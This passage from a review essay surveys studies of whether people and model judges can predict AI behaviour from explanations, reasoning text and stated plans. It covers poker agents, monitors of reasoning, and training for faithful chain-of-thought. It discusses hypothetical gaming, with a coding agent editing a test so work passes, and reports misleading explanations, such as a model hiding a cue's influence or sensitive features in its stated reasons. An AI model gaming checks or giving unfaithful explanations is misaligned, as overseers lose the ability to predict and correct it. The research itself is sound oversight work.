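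One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4 had cited the difference in shape and weight, which suggests the alteration would change its answer. But it had also said that awards and pins have different purposes and that the game would damage the Oscars, and the alteration removes neither objection. The participant had to guess which of these reasons GPT-4's answer depended on.

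From the rise in accuracy, from 61.4% to 63.4%, Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model's behaviour, though they call the improvement modest and uneven. They give 100 judgements for each kind of follow-up, or 700 per phase, so the two points amount to 14 more correct predictions. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

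$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.026$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. The result is therefore compatible with explanations having no effect, or even making people slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, an experiment analysed this way would need about 9,200 judgements per phase.

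The judgements were not independent, because the same questions came up in both phases. A paired analysis would account for this by counting only the predictions that changed between right and wrong. Suppose that, with the explanations, 24 wrong predictions became right and 10 right ones became wrong. The net gain is 14, and McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, gives $14/\sqrt{34} \approx 2.4$, which is statistically significant. If 74 became right and 60 became wrong, the net gain is again 14, but the test gives 1.2, which is not significant. Hong and Roth report neither these counts nor any significance test. A full analysis would also allow for each participant making about 25 judgements per phase, because a few unusual people or questions could shift the total. Hase and Bansal handled this in their study by resampling both people and questions. As in that study, some of any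 gain could come from seeing the questions a second time.

The kind of follow-up question mattered far more than the explanation:

| Kind of follow-up | Example of the change | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Free choice of question | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Free choice of question | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | Free choice of question | 58% | 58% |
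| Reversed assumption | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | A question about an animal as a pet now specifies a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Substituted word | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

The largest rise was six points, for added context. With only 100 judgements in each cell, even that rise has an unpaired interval of about −5 to +17 points.

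People predicted best where the model's answer usually stayed the same. In Hong and Roth's count on the full question set, the answer changed for 53% of questions with reversed assumptions and 35% to 40% of the other three kinds of edited question. Always predicting "same answer as before" would therefore be right roughly 60% to 65% of the time on those three kinds. The participants did better than this on those kinds, but they were right less than half the time on reversed assumptions. Perhaps they expected reversing an assumption to change GPT-4's answer more often than it did.

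### What people did with the explanations

The participants' written reasons help explain why the average gain was so small. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that the answer to the follow-up question also depended on. For example, one participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible students, and from this inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students in the US are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question, participants had already predicted that GPT-4 would give the same answer, so the explanation added little.

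Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer.

In the most worrying cases, a participant dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one participant to predict that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each pattern occurred. The developer at the online shop could easily make the same mistake. If the agent writes a careful paragraph about rounding errors, the developer may expect it to repair the function, although its choice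 may depend on whether it has permission to edit the test.

Participants' mean confidence rose from 3.21 (about "moderately confident") to 4.38 (between "confident" and "very confident"), yet more than a third of their predictions were still wrong. Part of the rise may come from the instructions. The participants' guideline described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the *follow-up* question, but the explanation on the example screen is about the original question. Anyone who believed they were reading the reasons for the answer they had to predict had good reason to feel confident. Participants also rated how confident they were that they could "reason about" the answer, which differs from how likely they thought their guess was to be right.

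Hong and Roth report only average confidence, so it is unclear whether participants were at least more confident when they were right.

### Earlier tests of explanations

In older experiments, the explanations were usually pictures or lists of weights. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. They recruited 280 online workers. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The explanations were either the model's confidence in its five most likely answers or maps of the parts of the image that influenced it. None significantly improved the predictions, whether participants saw them during practice, during the test or both.

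Practice with feedback did help. Participants who saw the model's actual responses to 50 practice items then predicted its exact answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those without feedback. Always choosing the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. The participants had learned, for instance, that the model usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. But each participant worked with a single question and 100 images, so these habits were much easier to spot than those of an agent that gets a new task every day.

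*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) later reported a more positive result with the same kind of system. Explanations made people better at predicting the system's answers would be wrong when they were, which are the cases a supervisor most needs to catch. People were also more likely to predict correctly when they rated the explanations as more helpful. Hase and Bansal found no such link for their explanations, so ratings may be informative only for some formats.

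Hase and Bansal used 2,166 responses to compare five kinds of explanation on movie reviews and income records. A method called LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output and their weights, raised people's accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points, give or take 8.8. Their prototype method, which shows a similar earlier case, raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one in 20 would be significant by chance, so both results need replication.

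One of their failures resembles the Boeing case. A classifier had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one explanation method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. A changed version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other substitutions, and the classifier rated it negative. After seeing some kind of explanation, people predicted the new rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses. Knowing that "bittersweet" was the reason may have been enough to predict the original rating, but it doesn't show how the classifier would rate the review without that word. An agent's stated reasoning has the same gap when it gives a reason for the planned action but doesn't indicate what the agent would do if that reason no longer held.

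Chen, Zhong and colleagues extended the counterfactual test to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it was.

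Chen and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer to each follow-up question, and dropped the questions where it didn't. On the rest, the implied answer matched the model's about 80% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to Hong and Roth's 63.4%, because the filter removed more than 40% of the questions on StrategyQA, and those were presumably the hardest to predict. The main result also doesn't show how much the explanations helped, since there was no condition without them. Reasoning written before the answer did not predict the model's answers to follow-up questions substantially better than explanations written afterward.

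Readers' predictions depend strongly on the explanation they are given. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, the match between readers' predictions and the model's later answers fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. How correct and coherent people found an explanation was unrelated to how well they could predict from it.

### Predicting an agent's next move in a game

These tests all concern single answers, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) asked people to predict an agent's actions. The agent was a neural network that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack one of four objects on a map. The 124 participants, who had no background in AI, predicted each move and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw bars showing the agent's estimated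 score for each option, one saw maps of what had influenced those estimates, one saw both, and one saw neither. Because the explanations came after each prediction, they could help only with later moves.

At the end, participants who had seen both kinds of explanation described how the agent made decisions significantly better than those who had seen neither, but their predictions were not consistently better. When the agent did not attack a weak enemy tank that threatened a friendly object, 77% of all participants predicted its move wrongly, and most of those participants expected it to attack the tank. At two other decision points, every group scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. No group's accuracy improved over the session.

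Too much information sometimes seems to have made people's predictions less accurate. At three decision points, the group with both kinds of explanation was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both kinds tried to take everything into account. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

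Anderson and colleagues' results also show that people can describe an agent well and still predict its next action poorly. The developer at the shop might accurately explain how her coding agent generally works but not foresee that it will change the test. The researchers deliberately used a simple game, and they warn that their results may not hold for more complex ones.

Other researchers used the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched a ten-second clip and chose the agent's next action from three descriptions, or answered "I don't know". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a similar task with 30 participants, who first saw explanations of some of the agent's behaviour and then predicted its next action in new situations. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025)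 asked people to predict five steps of a scripted agent moving around a grid. The researchers stopped at five partly to avoid tiring participants, and fatigue would be an even greater problem in a test with long passages of reasoning.

### Whether a model can stand in for the people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the predictor instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, uses a model's prediction scores to estimate how useful explanations are to people. This works only if the predictor responds to explanations much as people do.

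Hong and Roth's evidence on this point is discouraging. Their model judge made the same prediction as the human participants 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two predictors who each answer "yes" half the time would agree on 50% of questions by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would then be only

$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.20$$

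These overall figures match the average for GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker of the two judges. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, averaged about 56.6% across question types in both phases, so it was no better as a substitute for people.

Chen and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with their annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (kappa 0.486 versus 0.504). The annotators had passed an entrance test and followed a strict rule about what an explanation implies, which probably made them easier to imitate than volunteers guessing freely. Hong and Roth do not report how often their participants agreed with one another, so some of the disagreement with the model may be ordinary variation between people.

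Explanations also raised accuracy much more for the model judges than for people. Averaged over all conditions, the gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, compared with two for people. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, and explanations made them decline less often. With one set of follow-up questions and GPT-4's reasoning text, the stronger judge's overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. Model judges can also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail.

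### Predicting a language-model agent

A brief search of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people predict a language-model agent's next action from its reasoning text. In one of the closest experiments, Hong and Roth's participants read a language model's text but predicted its answer to a separate yes-or-no question. In another, Anderson and colleagues' participants predicted a sequence of actions, but they saw charts instead of reasoning, and the agent had only four options.

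It is therefore unknown how accurately a developer would predict a coding agent's next command. She might do much better than 63% when the agent has already announced its next action. She also knows her own code and may know the agent's habits, but she has no short list of possible actions to choose from. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved from yes-or-no answers to longer outputs. It found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

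These experiments also don't show whether people can tell which of an agent's actions they are likely to predict wrongly. None of them followed people working with the same language model for days or weeks. Participants lost little by predicting wrongly, though some missed out on a small bonus.

In real work, a wrong prediction can cause harm. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a call for workshop papers, gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in `.gitignore`, a list of files that a project's version-control system should skip. If the belief is false, the user may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. The agent may never mention those files in its reasoning text, so the user could read all of it and still not discover the mistake.

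## Experiments in which another model predicts

Researchers can test many models on thousands of cases by using language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues used five language models to test the explanations of 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations improved predictions by more than the two points that Hong and Roth measured with people. But the predictors got most of that benefit even when the explanation came from a different model than the one they were predicting.

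### Gains across 18 models

The 7,000 pairs of related cases came from seven datasets. Six contain records about people, such as heart patients, bank customers and employees who might resign. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. The model under test answered the first case in each pair and explained its answer. The predictors guessed its answer to the second case, with and without seeing the explanation.

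Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG, the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
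| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. NSG rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, but the second-smallest Gemma model scored highest in its family, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Sonnet. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but size stops mattering once a model reaches a modest level of capability. If so, a developer who switches to a more capable agent should not expect its explanations to be more useful for predicting its actions.

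For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also tried giving predictors the raw reasoning text instead of these explanations, which were written for a reader. The reasoning helped too, but less than the explanations. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find. The prompt also asked for the important factors in the explanation but did not ask for them in the reasoning. A developer might learn more from asking her agent for a short explanation before a risky step than from reading pages of its reasoning, although the researchers did not test agents.

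The models also rated their confidence in each answer. For all eight proprietary models, explanations helped predictors more when the model reported high confidence than when it reported medium confidence. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gains were 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 points at medium confidence. Across all models, however, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct.

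Part of the gain comes from correcting a habit of the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often guessed that the model would change its answer. When its answer in fact stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. The contribution of this correction to the total gain depends on how often answers stayed the same. If they did so in about 65% of pairs, it would account for all of Qwen3-32B's 11.9-point gain, since

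$$0.65 \times (38.8 - 20.4) \approx 12.0$$

In that case, the explanations would not have helped this predictor spot real changes, which are the cases a supervisor most needs to anticipate.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model, and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the other eight models. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

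The five predictors' errors overlap far more than they would by chance. After reading GPT-5.2's explanation, an average predictor was wrong about the model in 18% of cases. If the errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together in $0.18^5$, or about 0.02%, of cases, but they were all wrong in 7.7%. So when an average predictor was wrong, the other four were also wrong more than two fifths of the time, and asking a second or third model would often not have exposed the error.

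One of these cases is a dilemma about a car with no brakes. If the car continues straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing against a red signal. Each group has two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. Its stated reasons were that the number of deaths was equal, that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable.

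The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although every reason it had given still applied and a reader would expect it to continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others.

Both models spared the women each time. A reader who ignored the explanation and assumed that the models favoured women would have predicted both answers correctly. But the researchers sampled each answer only once, so this pair alone cannot show whether the models favoured women or chose arbitrarily between equal numbers of deaths. In another such dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily". Asking the same question many times would distinguish the two. Either way, a reader could not have predicted the second decision from the principle. The developer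 at the online shop would take the same risk if her agent wrote "tests define the requirement, so I leave them alone" and she assumed it would follow that rule for the rest of the run.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave her executive job as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. When the record was changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. Both features changed at once, so the example does not show which of them mattered.

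Despite such cases, the overall pattern gives little support for the suspicion that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. In the breast cancer data, a change in radiation therapy made them 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use the factors most relevant to the task.

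The usefulness of explanations also varied greatly by subject. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30.4%, meaning predictors made 30% more errors with the explanations than without them. Explanations that help on average across subjects may therefore not help with the particular kind of work a developer gives her agent.

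### A model's own explanation and an outsider's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from another model, of a different family, that had given the same answer to the same case. They also excluded predictors that belonged to either model's family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation | Difference in points |
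|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and all five differences were statistically significant but small. Outside explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, and the models' own explanations added roughly one more correct prediction per hundred.

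One example shows where the difference can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, poorly paid saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the strongest reason, while Sonnet pointed to a low salary and an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In a second case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's second prediction when they read that model's explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

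Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outsider cannot get from its inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage could come from the model's access to its own reasoning text. But the Gemma models, which do not write out reasoning before answering, also had an advantage, and the researchers see this as a sign of introspection.

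The experiment gives firmer support to a weaker conclusion, that a model's stated reasons fit its own later decisions slightly better than another model's reasons do. This could happen without introspection. If training has taught GPT-5.2 to associate short tenure with resignation, that association could shape both its predictions and its explanations of them. The outside models were also weak competitors, because each had explained its own answer and had never tried to explain the other model's. A harder test would first let an outside model study the other model's past decisions.

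In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already built an outside explainer of this kind for simpler agents. The agents searched a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer cleared rubble and a medic rescued victims. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent's behaviour, then gave a language model the branch of the tree that applied to the current situation. The language model wrote an explanation, and the researchers measured, among other things, whether it correctly predicted the agent's next action.

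The record of past behaviour mattered most when the current move was ambiguous. An engineer heading east might be exploring every room before clearing any rubble, or clearing rubble as soon as it found some, and its next action would depend on which. In 20 ambiguous cases where the agent was exploring, the explanations named the right strategy 18 times with the tree and never without it. Without the tree, the language model tended to assume that the agent would clear rubble immediately. These agents had only a few moves and fixed strategies, so the result is more useful as history than as evidence about current coding agents. It does suggest that a developer who has watched an agent for weeks may know something that its latest explanation leaves out.

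### Whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning

A reader may also be less capable than the agent, as a person or a cheap monitoring model may be. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each text at many points and asked two much smaller models to continue from there and answer the question. Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts. If $\mu(x)$ is their accuracy after reading the first $x$ percent of the text, and $X$ is the set of cutting points, then

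$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Suppose the small models are right 30% of the time after a quarter of the text, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end. The transfer utility is the average of these four figures, 60%. A text that helps the small models early scores higher than one whose steps make sense only once the answer appears.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th of 12 in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 70% and came first. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Strong models may skip steps that they don't need but a weaker reader does. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were exceptions that did well on both measures, but their texts were long and repetitive.

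The ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, when the researchers counted only the passages before the correct answer first appeared. This suggests that the high scorers did not simply reveal the answer early. The ranking also changed little when the researchers used other small models as readers.

The property that Roytburg and colleagues call legibility is closer to coverage for a particular reader, because the small models were asked to solve the problem, not to predict what the strong model would do. The two tasks had the same answer because the researchers used only problems that the strong models had solved. For a supervisor, the tasks have different answers when the agent is about to make a mistake.

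In a second experiment, which is closer to supervision, weak monitors judged whether reasoning texts were correct, including texts with real or inserted mistakes. In mathematics, their warnings were more often right for models with higher transfer utility, with rank correlations of about 0.9. On logic puzzles with inserted mistakes, their warnings were also more often right for these models, but the monitors did not catch a larger share of the mistakes. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking a scientific claim takes knowledge that the text does not supply. A coding agent's reasoning mixes claims that a weak reader can check from the text, such as the arithmetic of the lost cent, with claims the reader would have to look up, such as how an outside payment service rounds.

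The study left out proprietary models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning. Developers who use these models also see only summaries, and the results do not show how much of the reasoning the summaries include.

### Training models to write more predictive explanations

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes using a predictor's accuracy as a reward for training a model to explain its behaviour, as well as a measure of the explanations. It points out that an explanation can be useful even if the behaviour it describes is bad. For example, a model that accurately reports that it refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" has a poor policy, but an auditor would know when to expect a refusal.

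Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to reasoning text. They added a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. A predictor read the model's reasoning and guessed what the model would answer without the cue. Training favoured reasoning that led to a correct guess. When the predictor guessed wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the new version became a training example if the predictor then guessed correctly.

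The method worked well with cues. On one set of logic questions, a monitor detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After the model was trained, the monitor detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the model first reasoned that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong. It then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it was acceptable. The model still deferred to the user after training, but a reader could see that it was doing so.

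With ordinary changes to the question, such as asking about a different mineral, predictors became only about two points more accurate. On two of the four main datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning text.

Whether the improvement carries over depends on what changes:

- It carried over to cues that the model had not seen in training. For Qwen3-235B, a combined score for detections and false alarms rose from 35% to 70% on such cues.
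- It carried over to new subjects. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.
- It hardly carried over to cues that argue against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%.
- It did not carry over between planted cues and ordinary changes.

There is less evidence about new readers. Hase and Potts found gains with two different predictors, but both were language models. Text optimized for one predictor may not inform a person equally well.

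Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for training material in behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an investigating model look for odd responses and edit the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Such a difference is unlikely to be a fluke across repeated samples, but it could be one in a single pair of answers.

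They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted cues. Training them to write open explanations of their behaviour gave weaker, mixed results. The developer at the shop might therefore get a more reliable answer from an agent trained this way if she asked "would you still edit the function if the test file were writable?" than if she asked it to explain itself, though nobody has yet shown this for an agent in the middle of a task.

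### From model predictors to people and agents

A model can predict another model's outputs well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. They chose cases on which the classifier was wrong half the time, so a predictor that always named the correct class would score 50%. Given only the task and the class names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Perhaps the same misleading phrases fooled both models. A person might not be fooled, and would then predict the classifier less accurately.

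Adding explanations changed few predictions. In a test where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method linked the dentist class to words about teeth, while another listed words about professors as evidence against it. Predictors had the same average score with both. When the researchers hid the class names to force the predictors to use the explanations, the best explanation only revealed which label stood for which class.

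Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting each predictor's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, but the gain still depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the three weaker ones 11 to 12, because the strong ones were already more accurate without explanations. The five largely agreed on which models gave the best explanations, so the rankings are more likely to hold for new predictors than the size of the gain. It is unknown whether the rankings hold for people. A model reads all 722 words of a reasoning text and may pick up on regularities in wording that a person would miss. A person may also know facts about the company that no predictor has.

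These cases differ even more from agent steps. Each case allows only two answers and starts the model afresh, whereas by step 40 of a repair the shop's agent has read files, run tests and perhaps changed its plan. Even for single questions, the gains are smaller outside the medical and business records. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their investigation on models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning text.

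In a long deployment, the agent's situation also increasingly differs from the one it explained. An explanation written on Monday may accurately describe how the agent handles a rounding error that day, but by Friday the developer may be applying it to a different module, after a model update. None of these experiments measured how quickly an explanation becomes less useful.

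## Comparing what agents say with what they do

When a prediction fails, either the reader misjudged the agent or the agent did something other than what it announced. Comparing the agent's words with its actions can distinguish these cases, and it doesn't require a reader. How well the words match the actions depends heavily on how far apart they are. Agents nearly always carry out a decision they announced one line earlier. They often depart from a plan they wrote at the start of a task, and what they say in a separate conversation about their values, or about whether they need a tool, can poorly predict what they do.

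### Poker decisions with a reference action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another. In poker, a program can compute a reasonable action for every decision from two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot, which the program estimated with 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the price of staying in the hand:

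$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{amount to call}}{\text{pot} + \text{amount to call}}$$

A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 16.7%, and calling breaks even if her equity is also 16.7%. Wang's reference rule, a simple yardstick rather than an optimal strategy, is roughly to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is up to five percentage points above them, and raise if it is higher.

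Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. Wang prompted the model at one of the four seats to reason step by step, write its decision on a line beginning with "DECISION", and then send the action in a format the program could execute. This let Wang check separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the stated decision.

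The match between decision and action looked very different depending on how Wang identified the decision:

| Model | Mismatches, decision taken from free text | Responses where this method found a decision | Mismatches, decision taken from the tagged line | Responses with a usable tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
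| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text method searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and used the last one it found. Suppose a model writes "I should raise here. With a weaker hand it would be best to call", and then raises. The method extracts "call" and records a contradiction where a person would see none. Reasoning text often includes rejected options, so this error is common.

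Flash-Lite gives the cleanest comparison, because both of its rates seem to come from the same 441 decisions. The tags show about 8 mismatches, while the free-text method gave about 74 among the 335 decisions it could extract. At least 66 of those 74, or about nine in ten, were therefore extraction errors. Haiku's 0.7% has a narrow confidence interval, which suggests that it comes from a larger, separate run with a more structured prompt, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

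These low rates were measured when the model announced its decision in the same response as the action, where it can copy the word from the line above. The study therefore provides little evidence about plans stated many steps earlier. The tag also names only the kind of action, so a model that announces a raise and then bets ten times what a reader expected still counts as consistent. So would a coding agent that announced "edit" and then edited the wrong file.

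Even a rate of 0.7% would matter in a long run. If it carried over to an agent's steps and the mismatches were independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps would be

$$1 - 0.993^{200} \approx 0.75$$

### Restating a rule and breaking it

Wang found more mismatches between the reasoning and the stated decision. In a separate run, the prompt gave Haiku the decision rule and told it to write four labelled lines: its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In one response, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly restated that it should raise if its equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. Its equity was far above the resulting threshold of 0.217, but it announced a call, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

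The call was reasonable. With 10 chips to pay and 50 in the pot, it would gain $0.42 \times 60 - 10 = 15.2$ chips on average, before any later betting. But a reader who saw only the first three lines would have predicted a raise. If she waited for the fourth line, she would have predicted the call but had almost no time to respond.

Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these. In 37.8% of the 653, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 15 points. Another 28.8% were close decisions. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), Haiku broke the rule it had just restated, and 99.5% of these breaches were risk-averse, with Haiku calling, checking or folding when the rule implied a raise. On average, its stated equity was 19 points above the threshold for raising.

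Wang argues that Haiku must be letting cautious language override its calculation, because a model that couldn't compare the numbers would err in both directions. The large margins support this, but the 99.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising is the most aggressive action available, so when the rule implies a raise, any breach has to be cautious. Judging the asymmetry requires knowing how often the rule implied folding or calling, because Haiku could have been too bold only in those cases.

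Further support comes from an experiment in which Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats, and raise whenever the rule implied it, even with a weak-looking hand. Breaches fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The experiment shows that a prompt can reduce the bias, but not that cautious wording caused the bias, because the instruction also pushed Haiku directly towards raising.

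A collaborator who noticed this habit could use it to predict Haiku's actions, but it might not help her predict another model's. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the restated rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the run with labelled lines. DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came mainly from misjudging its equity and from close calls.

Wang notes that checking a decision against the model's own rule doesn't require the reference action to be right. But the count of 218 breaches covers only decisions that differed from the reference action, so it excludes any case where Haiku broke its rule and still chose that action.

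### Phone agents that don't name their next action

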